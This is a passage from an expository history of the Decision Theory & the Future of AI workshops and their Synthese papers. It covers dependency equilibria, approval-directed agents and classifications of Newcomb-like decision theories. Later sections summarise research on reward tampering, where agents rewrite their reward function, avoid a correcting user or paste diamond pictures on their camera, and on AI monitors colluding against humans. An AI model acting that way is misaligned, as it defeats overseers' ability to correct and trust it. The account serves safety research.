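Reuben Stern, who had spoken at the Cambridge workshop, joined Liu, Hartmann and Price in organising the second one, in Munich. They wanted to connect decision theory with research that might soon matter to it, and gave quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference as examples. When Liu (2018), in *CFP*, announced the workshop in March, the dates were 26–28 July, but the talks took place on 27 and 28 July. The programme from LCFI, the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, lists eleven:

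| Speaker | Affiliation | Title | Subject, judging by the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Briegel | Innsbruck | To be announced | Unknown |
| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | Goal Alignment in Reinforcement Learning | AI safety |
| Teresa Scantamburlo | Bristol | The Progress of Machine Decisions | Machine learning at large |
| Dominik Janzing | Amazon | Principle of Independence of Mechanisms in Machine Learning and Physics | Causal inference |
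| Benjamin Eva | Konstanz | The Similarity of Causal Structure | Causal inference |
| Christian List | London School of Economics | Representing Moral Judgments | Ethics |
| Wolfgang Spohn | Konstanz | From Nash to Dependency Equilibria | Newcomb-like problems |
| Johannes Treutlein | TU Berlin | How the Decision Theory of Newcomblike Problems Differs Between Humans and Machines | Newcomb-like problems |
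| Tina Eliassi-Rad | Northeastern | Just Machine Learning | Fairness |
| Aidan Lyon | Maryland | To be announced | Unknown |
| Zoe Cremer | ETH Zürich | Preserving AI Control via the Use of Theoretical Neuroinformatics in Empirical Ethics | AI safety |

By this count, two talks were about Newcomb-like problems, two were about AI safety, and two, or three if Janzing's is included, were about fairness or machine learning in general. Spohn's talk is in the first group because he discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, which can be a Newcomb problem for each player.

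Newcomb's problem was not much less prominent than in 2017, when Briggs and Kumar gave the talks closest to it. The larger change was that List and Eliassi-Rad spoke about morality and justice, which had not been the main subject of any talk in Cambridge. Only one of the three fields the organisers had named, causal inference, is recognisable in the titles. Briegel is a quantum physicist and Eliassi-Rad studies networks, so the organisers may have had them in mind for the other two fields.

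DECISION-AI named seven invited speakers, but not Everitt, Treutlein, Eva or Cremer. Cremer was also handling local logistics. Some of the four had presumably answered the open call in PhilEvents' *2nd Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for anonymous abstracts by 30 April. Speakers outside the invited list therefore gave both safety talks and the only talk with Newcomb's name in its title. Everitt had co-written the 2015 paper on extending CDT and EDT to sequences of actions, and the series later published his work on reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the process that rewards it. No speaker gave MIRI as an affiliation, and Ahmed was again absent.

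### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Spohn had already taken part in the disputes behind these meetings. He had argued in 1977 that an agent's degrees of belief about its own acts make no sense, and Soares and Fallenstein credited him with an idea like Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. His Munich talk, *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, had the same title as a paper he gave in Amsterdam in 2008 and later published (Spohn 2010). *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) contains the definition of these equilibria and worked examples. He had thought of the concept 24 years before the 2007 paper, but put it aside because he doubted it made sense.

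Spohn returned to it because of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob will play the game exactly a hundred times. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Spohn accepted that this follows from the standard assumptions, but he regarded it as a refutation of the theory of rationality behind them. He concluded that the single-round game needed another look.

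An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no player has a reason to depart from. Spohn used the payoffs from the game that FairBot plays: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to defect, because defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does.

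In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical referee draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only his or her own part. This is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by disobeying. Such a referee can help the players in some games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the referee tells Ann to cooperate, she still earns 1 more by defecting.

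Spohn changed what the players compare. When Ann considers a different act, she no longer holds her beliefs about Bob fixed. Let p be a probability distribution over the combinations of Ann's acts (a₁, a₂ and so on) and Bob's (b₁, b₂ and so on), and let u be Ann's utility. Then p is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act aᵢ that has a positive probability and every alternative aⱼ:

Σₖ p(bₖ | aᵢ) × u(aᵢ, bₖ) ≥ Σₖ p(bₖ | aⱼ) × u(aⱼ, bₖ)

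and the same is true for Bob. Each side of the inequality is EDT's formula, with Bob's acts as the states of the world. In a dependency equilibrium, then, every act that either player might perform is one that EDT permits. Spohn interpreted the probabilities of Ann's acts as other people's beliefs about her, in keeping with his view of 1977.

Take these probabilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
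|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If Ann cooperates, the probability that Bob does too is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. If she defects, it is 0.25. Her acts are worth:

Cooperate: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

Defect: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

Neither act is better than the other, and Bob is in the same position, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

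The table is one member of a family. If x is the probability that each player cooperates, the family is:

Both cooperate: ½x(1 + x)

Only Ann cooperates: ½x(1 − x)

Only Bob cooperates: ½x(1 − x)

Both defect: ½(1 − x)(2 − x)

Both acts are then worth 1 + x to each player. At x = 0.9, Bob cooperates with probability 0.95 if Ann does and 0.45 if she does not, and each of her acts is worth 1.9. At x = 1, both players are certain to cooperate and each gets 2.

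At that point the formula runs into the problem that Soares and Fallenstein had raised for EDT. Defecting has probability 0, so the probability of Bob's act given that Ann defects is 0/0. Spohn solved this by approaching x = 1 through a sequence of distributions in which every combination has a positive probability. As x approaches 1, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects approaches 0.5, and the value of defecting approaches 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating, and mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

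Cooperating can also be worth strictly more than defecting. Suppose both players nearly always cooperate, and in the rare cases where one defects, the other almost always does too. Cooperating is then worth about 2 and defecting about 1. Spohn generalised this into a theorem that a combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

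The theorem also applies to Hawk and Dove, a game in which two players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if both stand firm. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. When the players do equally well, the most each can get is 4⅔ in a Nash equilibrium, 5¼ in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

### Too many equilibria

Dependency equilibria permit cooperation, but they also permit much else. Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium, at x = 0, and so is a distribution that gives a probability of one third each to mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Ann cooperating alone. In that distribution, Ann's expected payoff is 1 and Bob's is 2, whichever action each chooses, although the game is symmetric. Spohn thought the most interesting equilibria were those that could not be improved for one player without making the other worse off. In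 the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium.

This does not help with Matching Pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match, while Bob wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and each wins half the time. But in one dependency equilibrium, the coins always match. Bob expects to lose whichever side he shows, so he has no reason to prefer one. He is like the traveller whom Death finds in either city, except that Ann is an ordinary player and the definition gives him no reason to think she can foresee his choice.

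### A common cause instead of a causal loop

Ann and Bob choose separately. If Bob had watched Ann choose, his act could depend on hers. But for her act to depend on his as well, it seems the two acts would have to cause each other. Spohn himself wrote that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense".

He answered that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. Ann's state of mind as she faces the choice, including her beliefs, desires and intentions, causes her act. Spohn called this state her decision situation. An ordinary decision model represents it but does not include it among the things she reasons about. In Spohn's reflexive decision model, she can also consider what her state of mind has caused besides her act. In Newcomb's problem, this could include the predictor's decision to fill the box, so Spohn thought there was a case for taking one box even from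 a causal point of view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, something has shaped both players' states of mind together, and he called the result an entanglement.

Spohn thought this improved on a simpler argument for cooperation, the "mirror principle" that two people in the same situation act in the same way. If Ann and Bob both believe this, they expect that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they prefer to cooperate. Spohn agreed with the conclusion but found the argument too quick, because two players who both defect have also acted alike. The principle is also hard to apply to games in which the players' positions differ, but dependency equilibria exist in those games too.

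The weak point is Spohn's claim that the players are free either to maintain the entanglement and cooperate or to break it and defect. A two-boxer will ask why Ann should not break it while Bob maintains it, which would earn her 3. If she cannot do this alone, it is unclear in what sense she is free to break it. It is also harder to say what would entangle two strangers than two copies of a program, which have an obvious common cause because somebody wrote the code that both run. Spohn said in 2007 that he had room only to outline his defence, and his *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* treats the causal question at greater length.

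Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, later gave a detailed formal account of the concept that keeps the players' choices causally independent while letting their beliefs connect them. Mathematicians study the equations as a problem in geometry. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) named the set of points that satisfy them the "Spohn variety", and Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, showed that every Nash equilibrium lies on it. According to the University of Konstanz's *CASCB talk*, Spohn has also worked on how far various evolutionary processes lead to these equilibria. If such a process regularly led to cooperation, that would help explain why players should expect one equilibrium and not another.

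### Treutlein on humans and machines

Treutlein spoke directly after Spohn. He does not seem to have published his talk, and Oesterheld (2019) cites it only as a talk, in a footnote to *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. The footnote explains that the right decision theory for people may not be the right one to build into an AI system, and Oesterheld cites Kumar's 2017 talk for the same point. Treutlein and Oesterheld had already written an unpublished manuscript together, "A wager for evidential decision theory".

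Like Briggs, whose 2017 talk he cited, Oesterheld thought CDT and EDT probably agree in most situations, but he expected software that exists in many copies to be an exception. Copies of present-day programs might interact only in ways a programmer has fixed. Oesterheld expected later systems to pursue goals and decide more flexibly. Copies would then face the practical question of what to infer about one another from their own choices. He also pointed out that under EDT, as under CDT, an agent should switch to a slightly different theory, so a supporter of either theory might not want to install it.

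Oesterheld did this research while working at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, and he cited three talks from the first two workshops. These citations are better evidence than an attendance list would be that the series reached people working on AI safety. However, he used the talks to support or locate points in his argument and did not say that any of them had changed his mind.

The workshop also included people from outside philosophy. The participant Dilectiss Liu discussed machine learning methods and decision algorithms with academics and people from industry, according to the University of Tübingen's *At the "DECISION-AI II" in München* (2018).

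### Canberra and the cancelled meeting in Beijing

The third workshop, on 26 and 27 August 2019, was by invitation only. Liu and colleagues later described it as the first meeting outside Europe. Its local partner was the Australian National University's Humanising Machine Intelligence project, whose aim was to design "morally defensible machine intelligence", according to ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence*. Seth Lazar and Alan Hájek, both at the university, organised the workshop with Hartmann, Liu and Price.

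CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* lists nine speakers. Six were philosophers: Branden Fitelson, James Joyce, Anna Mahtani, Johanna Thoma, Annette Zimmermann and David Danks, who had also spoken in 2017. The other three, who worked on AI, were Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, and Finnian Lattimore of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that develops ethical machine learning and had a research agreement with the Canberra project.

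No titles or abstracts of the talks have turned up, so it is not known how many concerned Newcomb-like problems, safety or fairness, or what Dietterich and Walsh contributed. Joyce and Hájek had given consecutive talks on the last Monday of the 2015 conference, on whether agents can have beliefs about their own choices. Joyce spoke in Canberra, and Hájek and Price, who had disagreed with each other on this question, were among the organisers. There is no record that the three continued the argument there.

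The project had held a separate workshop on morality and machine intelligence a few days earlier, on 22 and 23 August. MINT Lab, a research group at the same university, lists three people from the decision theory meetings among the speakers: Eliassi-Rad, List (who took part remotely) and Julia Haas (who had spoken on pre-commitment in 2015).

The organisers planned to hold the fourth workshop at Peking University on 13–15 August 2020, according to DECISION-AI, but cancelled it because of Covid-19. In their 2021 editorial, they wrote, "We will be back!" From 2020 to 2024, Cambridge and LMU Munich ran a joint project with the same name as the series, according to LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

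## The papers published from the series, 2019 to 2021

The workshops' main publication is a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Liu, Hartmann and Price introduced its seven papers, some of which had appeared online in 2019, in *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021). They wrote that several of the papers had been talks at the workshops and others came from an open call, but they did not say which.

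In most cases the workshop programmes show whether a paper came from a talk or from the open call. Stern's and Jiji Zhang's papers closely match the abstracts that the DECISION-AI website gives for their 2017 talks. Everitt's talk in Munich was titled "Goal Alignment in Reinforcement Learning", according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2018). His paper with Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna is on a related subject and dates from 2019, after the open call had closed, so it probably grew out of the talk. Kenny Easwaran presented his paper at the 2015 Cambridge conference, which was not part of the series. Caspar Oesterheld, Jens Kipper, Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda spoke at neither the Cambridge nor the Munich workshop and are not in the list of Canberra speakers in CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III*, so they presumably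 answered the call. Oesterheld submitted his paper in January 2018, six months before the Munich workshop, so he must have added his reference to Treutlein's talk there while revising it.

The call for papers, in PhilEvents' *Synthese Special Issue on Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the challenge of making the long-term development of AI "safe and beneficial". Three years later the editors wrote more broadly about "getting AI right". They thought this needed a research community with links across academic disciplines and countries, and to policy and industry. Liu and colleagues called building one a "sociological" engineering challenge. They wanted the community to answer questions such as how to make a machine's decisions understandable to people and what cognitive science could contribute.

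The seven papers mostly address questions other than the ones the editors raised. None of their abstracts mentions news feeds or prison sentences, the editors' examples of decisions that matter, and none of the papers is about making decisions understandable. Four are about causation or rely heavily on causal models. The authors came from a wide range of fields, as the editors said, but they did not always engage with one another's work. Oesterheld and Easwaran both wrote about Newcomb's problem, and neither cites the other.

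### Two decision theories in one machine

Kumar had asked in 2017 which decision procedure people should install in an AI system. Oesterheld's paper deals with the complication that a system trained by rewards may not behave according to the theory its designers installed.

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that aims to maximise the score an overseer gives its actions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, had proposed the idea in 2014. Oesterheld used it as a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn it high numerical rewards. The overseer in the model represents the reward function, which calculates those rewards.

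The overseer wants the agent to produce good results, which she measures by a utility function U. Once the agent has acted, she estimates how much utility there is, using the act a, whatever she has observed of the world o, and everything the agent knew. She can do this in two ways:

Overseer who uses EDT: score = E(U | a, o)

Overseer who uses CDT: score = E(U | do(a), o)

E stands for the expected value, and do(a) has the same meaning as in Pearl's causal graphs.

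An overseer who believes in CDT has to choose between giving scores she thinks are inaccurate and training an agent to choose wrongly. After the agent has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even she thinks the opaque box is probably empty, so the EDT formula gives her the most accurate estimate. But scores based on that estimate would reward the agent for taking one box, which she considers a mistake.

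The agent also needs a decision theory, because it has to predict which act will get the higher score R. It can compare acts by E(R | a), as EDT recommends, or by E(R | do(a)), as CDT recommends. The system therefore contains two decision theories, which may disagree.

Oesterheld showed that whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer can see. In one case, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has made, she scores the agent by that amount, whichever decision theory she uses. The agent's own theory then determines its choice. An EDT agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent expects $1,000 more from taking both, so it takes both.

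Now suppose someone secretly spends the money on whatever the utility function values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The overseer's decision theory then determines what the agent does. If she uses EDT, she gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes one box because it knows that its act causes its score. If she uses CDT and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she gives 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an EDT agent takes both.

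| | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money | Both boxes | One box |
| Overseer sees only the act | One box | Both boxes |

The reason is easy to state in symbols. If the overseer sees the money, R equals U, so the agent maximises E(U | a) or E(U | do(a)), depending on its own theory. If she sees only the act, R is a fixed number for each act. The two ways of predicting it then agree:

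E(R | do(a)) = E(R | a)

Oesterheld's proof also covers overseers who know more than the agent. It relies on the law of total expectation, which implies that you cannot expect new evidence to move your estimate in a particular direction. The agent's best guess at the overseer's better-informed estimate is therefore the agent's own estimate. Oesterheld warned that his results would be hard to extend to theories that do not calculate expected utility, because the law is about expected values.

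He left open what happens when the overseer learns something from both the act and the world, but one such case is easy to work out. Suppose the money stays hidden from an EDT overseer in a random fraction h of cases, and the agent follows CDT. Taking one box gains the agent 799,000 points when the money is hidden and costs it 1,000 when it is not. It therefore takes one box if:

h × 799,000 > (1 − h) × 1,000

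This is true whenever h is above 1/800. If the theories are swapped, the agent takes one box as long as the overseer sees the money in more than one case in 800. So the party that uses EDT nearly always determines the choice, because the difference in expected value between the options is far larger under EDT than under CDT. A designer who wants the agent to take both boxes would need to have both parties use CDT or have almost complete control over what the overseer sees.

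Oesterheld advised that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have her score each act before she sees its results. The scores would then be less accurate, so the agent might learn more slowly. If she looks at both the act and the results, her decision theory and the agent's need to match.

The model covers only single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation. It also leaves out Prisoner's Dilemmas between copies, because ordinary causal graphs cannot represent the logical connection between two runs of the same program. Oesterheld thought that one could add a node to the graph for the program's output, as Yudkowsky and Spohn had suggested, and that his results would still hold. A larger gap is that he assumed the agent follows either CDT or EDT, and did not try to establish which, if either, describes the learning algorithms that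 engineers use.

### Easwaran's classification

Easwaran sorted Newcomb-like problems in two ways, by their payoff tables and by the causal structure that makes the agent's acts and the states of the world go together. The problems that philosophers and MIRI's researchers had been arguing about fit a scheme of this kind:

| | A predictor foresees the act | A gene or lesion influences the act |
|---|---|---|
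| One act pays more in every state | Newcomb's problem | The smoking problem |
| The better act depends on the state | Death in Damascus | Egan's gun example |

Under CDT, the difference between the columns does not matter. A follower of the theory takes the better-paying act in the top row and has trouble deciding in the bottom row. Under FDT, the difference does matter, because a prediction depends on the agent's decision function and a lesion does not. Gibbard and Harper's view that both problems in the top row need the same answer amounts to saying that only the rows should matter.

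Easwaran sorted decision theories by which stage in the history of an act the agent imagines changing. A person has a certain character, settles on a way of deciding, makes a decision and then acts. Under CDT, the agent imagines changing only the act itself. If she instead imagines changing something earlier, such as her character, a prediction based on it changes too, and taking one box looks better.

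Easwaran placed MIRI's theories in this scheme and cited two MIRI papers, the long defence of FDT and Yudkowsky's older proposal, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He noted that Yudkowsky treats the agent as a deterministic algorithm, so the intervention has to be, in some sense, logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein had tried to solve this problem in 2015.

Easwaran also thought that some decision theories suggest a conflict between several relevant notions of rationality. Perhaps it is rational to take both boxes, but also rational to be the kind of person who takes only one. CDT could then be right about acts, and theories like FDT right about character. Yudkowsky and Soares would not welcome this compromise, because they meant FDT to tell people which acts to perform. It also offers little help to someone who has to choose how many boxes to take, since it gives two conflicting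 answers.

Easwaran's paper is the clearest example in the issue of a philosopher working on MIRI's ideas. He first developed his classification at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in September 2013, so the idea predates both the 2015 conference and the later series.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, later made a similar classification. Their graphs have separate points for the agent's act and for its decision rule, which fixes what it would do after each possible observation. They asked two things about each theory. One was whether the agent treats its choice as evidence, as a physical cause or as the output of an algorithm that may be running elsewhere. The other was whether it chooses an act in the light of what it has seen or chooses a whole rule as if it had seen nothing. They called a theory of the latter kind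 "updateless". This gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT, but choosing an act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

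The fifth row separates two ideas that FDT combines. An updateless CDT agent takes one box because the prediction physically depends on its decision rule. It still defects against its twin. Although both agents came from the same source code, changing its own rule has no physical effect on the twin's. An agent has a reason to cooperate only if it imagines changing the code's output everywhere it runs, or if it treats its choice as evidence.

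Easwaran had warned that problems with causal modelling affect decision theories in just the situations where Newcomb problems arise, and MacDermott and colleagues gave a good example. In principle, an experimenter could find out what CDT recommends by randomly assigning acts to many similar agents and recording how they do, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. But for FDT, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues thought updateless EDT was probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems like smoking, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

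### Beliefs about causes

Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu asked what the probabilities in a causal graph mean if they are an agent's own beliefs. A causal Bayesian network, a standard tool in AI, combines such a graph with probabilities for the results of interventions. One can read the graph as the causal structure the agent believes in, and the probabilities as its degrees of belief on the supposition that someone intervenes. To solve a difficulty other philosophers had found with this reading, Zhang and his co-authors proposed letting those degrees of belief be indeterminate, so that a set of probabilities replaces a single number.

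In his 2017 talk, Zhang had said that these sets should usually have gaps in them. One reason why gaps can be necessary is that averaging probabilities can destroy independence. Suppose you believe that two switches work independently, and that each is on with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, the same for both. If you average the two possibilities, each switch is on with probability 0.5, but the chance that both are on is:

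0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34

If the switches were independent, it would be 0.5² = 0.25. The average therefore contradicts your beliefs about the switches, so it can't be in your set of probabilities.

An agent with beliefs like these cannot always rank its options. For example, a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the first switch is on. The ticket is a bad buy if the probability of that is 0.2 and a good buy if it is 0.8, so neither buying nor refusing is clearly wrong. Seidenfeld and others had a theory of which options such an agent may choose, and the paper extends it to some cases in which the states of the world depend on the acts, such as the student's choice of whether to study.

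Stern's paper is about the common-sense idea that causes come before their effects. On the influential interventionist account of causation, X is a cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y, a definition that does not involve time. Stern argued that if causes do come first, one can work out whether X is causally relevant to Y from probabilities and the order of events, without considering interventions.

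This bears on the two-boxer's favourite argument, that an act is better if it has a better outcome whatever the state of the world. The student went wrong by using this argument when his studying would affect whether he passed. If he had already sat the exam, he could safely ignore any effect of a night out on his mark. Stern thought the common-sense assumption was especially useful for deciding when this argument applies. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption favours two-boxers, since the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. But it will not persuade Price, who had defined causal dependence so that the contents of the box can depend on a later choice.

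The other two papers are less closely related to Newcomb's problem. Zaffalon and Miranda extended a theory of rational choice for agents who cannot rank every pair of options to allow infinitely many possible prizes. Kipper argued that intelligence requires data compression, so a program that plays perfect chess by looking up every position in a table need not be intelligent.

### Reward tampering

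In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues worried that an agent whose goal is a high reward may find it easier to interfere with whatever produces the reward than to do its task. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains forgot to eat and sleep. A program could similarly rewrite its reward function, or stop its users from correcting it. Everitt and his colleagues thought that the agents of their time mostly could not do this on any serious scale, but that more capable agents would.

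Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is:

R = d × (diamonds in the area) + r × (rocks in the area)

The designers want d = 1 and r = −1, so that the agent collects diamonds, but by mistake the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past its user, she corrects both numbers. Two squares on the grid also let the agent switch d and r between −1 and 1 by stepping on them. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both to 1 and collects everything. One diamond and one rock then earn it 2 points a step, whereas the intended function would give it 0.

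To find such incentives without simulating an agent, the authors used causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with square nodes for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximise and circles for everything else. Solid arrows stand for causal influence, and dotted arrows lead from information to the decisions that can use it. The diagram for a modifiable reward function can be read like this:

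1. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the states of the world at three moments, and A₁ and A₂ are the agent's two actions. Arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, because the next state depends on the present one and on what the agent does.
2. Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ stand for the reward function that the computer is actually running at each moment. Θ* is the one the designers intended.
3. Arrows run to Θ₂ from Θ₁, Θ*, S₁ and A₁. The user may correct the function, and the agent may interfere with it.
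4. R₂, the reward at the second moment, has arrows from S₂ and Θ₂, because it depends on the state of the world and on the function that evaluates it.
5. There are therefore two routes from the first action to the second reward. A₁ → S₂ → R₂ is the one the designers want, in which the agent earns its reward by changing the world. In A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, it earns the reward by changing the function.

An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may affect another, so the diagram can be used to rule out an incentive but not to establish that one exists.

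One remedy goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent evaluates all its plans with the reward function it has now. At moment k, it stops maximising the first of these sums and maximises the second:

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) → Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

This removes the route A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, since the agent no longer gains if its reward function later gives higher rewards. But another route remains, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. If the reward function changes, the agent will later act in ways that are bad by its current standards. An agent that takes this into account will protect its reward function. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

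The authors therefore considered an agent that plans as if it would keep its present goals, even though it may not. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ in the agent's plan, so the agent has no reason to influence the function. It does not avoid the user, so she corrects it and it collects diamonds. Ignoring a foreseeable change of mind makes the agent willing to accept correction, though it would usually be a fault in a person. Several philosophers at the 2015 conference had spoken about the problems it causes for planning.

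Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but prevents it from influencing what it will learn from them. In one version, called direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward its designers intended and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that reward is. In the other, it maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

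| Design | Its attitude to the reward function | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | May tamper with it | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything |
| Uses its present function and expects changes | Protects it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes | Leaves it alone | Accepts correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | Seeks information about the intended function | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
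| Function it would have had under a harmless policy | Seeks information about that function | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

These results depend on up to three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must not carry information about how the world works, or the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction. It must also reward states of the world, not future versions of the reward function itself. The design that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions. Direct learning needs similar assumptions about the user's corrections.

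Privacy is hard to guarantee in the situations that interested MIRI. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. As an example, Everitt and colleagues cited work by LaVictoire and others on programs that read each other's code. A machine in Newcomb's problem would have a similar motive, since rewriting its goals would be a good way to become the kind of machine that the predictor rewards with a million dollars. Nothing in the design would remove that incentive.

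Another weakness of direct learning is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's corrections relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent with the harmless policy avoids this problem, but it can ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed that policy. Either agent might also pursue information too eagerly, for example by interrogating the user against her will. Everitt and colleagues suggested letting the agent learn in one of these ways while ignoring possible changes to the learning process, so that people could still switch that process off.

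An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged but feed it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent can do this by sticking pictures of diamonds on its own camera. One of the two remedies considered is a reward function with access to everything the agent has seen and done. Such a function could, in principle, reward only the exact sequence of moves that completes the task, but anyone who could write it would usually find it easier to program the moves directly.

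The more promising remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world rather than what its camera shows. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures still has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds, because it needs to predict what it will see if it takes the pictures off. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent's way of representing the world may also change as it learns, and an agent that anticipates this may try to prevent it, just as it would protect its reward function.

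Everitt and colleagues did not claim to have solved the wider problem of writing a good reward function. An agent with a badly chosen reward function will still pursue the wrong goal, even if it never tampers with that function. They also assumed that the agent learns while it is in use, and left turning their designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later work.

### Later use of the papers

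The 2023 classification by MacDermott and colleagues cites none of the seven papers from the special issue, although it covers nearly the same topics as Easwaran's paper, Everitt helped to write it, and Oesterheld commented on it. It does cite the 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, both papers on FDT, and other work by Oesterheld and Everitt. Stern cited forthcoming work by Easwaran in another paper on causal models and choice, but this is weaker evidence of the special issue's influence because both of them contributed to it.

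Oesterheld had asked which decision theory real learning algorithms follow, and in 2021 he and three co-authors took up the question in a paper on reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like environments. MacDermott and colleagues cited the paper as work on how a system's design and training influence its decision theory.

They also gave a different reason from MIRI's for wanting the answer. Some AI safety proposals have several systems monitor one another, assuming that each will report the others' misbehaviour because it gains by doing so. In game-theoretic terms, the designers hope for mutual defection. Systems that reason like EDT or FDT agents might cooperate instead, and so collude against the people they are supposed to protect. Although cooperation between copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma had counted in a theory's favour, it would be dangerous here, and a designer might prefer CDT because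 agents that follow it defect.

MacDermott and colleagues added that earlier studies of agents' incentives, including work by Everitt that the reward-tampering paper builds on, had assumed that the agents follow CDT. An agent that treats its acts as evidence could have reasons to tamper, or not to, that do not correspond to any causal path in the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues hoped that their graphs could also be used to analyse such agents' incentives.

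## What each side said and did afterwards, 2018 to 2026

Ahmed continued to defend EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), a book of about a hundred pages. He argued that people decide better when they think about what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. One chapter is about self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly for what it tells you about yourself. Another is about randomization, which he had used against CDT in his example of the coin in Damascus. No chapter is about FDT or UDT. An appendix explains a theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey that derives EDT's formula from conditions on an agent's preferences, as Joyce's theorem does for CDT.

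Among the philosophers at the 2015 conference, Easwaran and Greene wrote most directly about MIRI's theories. No published discussion of FDT by Joyce or Hájek has turned up. Liu and Price did not mention MIRI's work in their 2019 papers.

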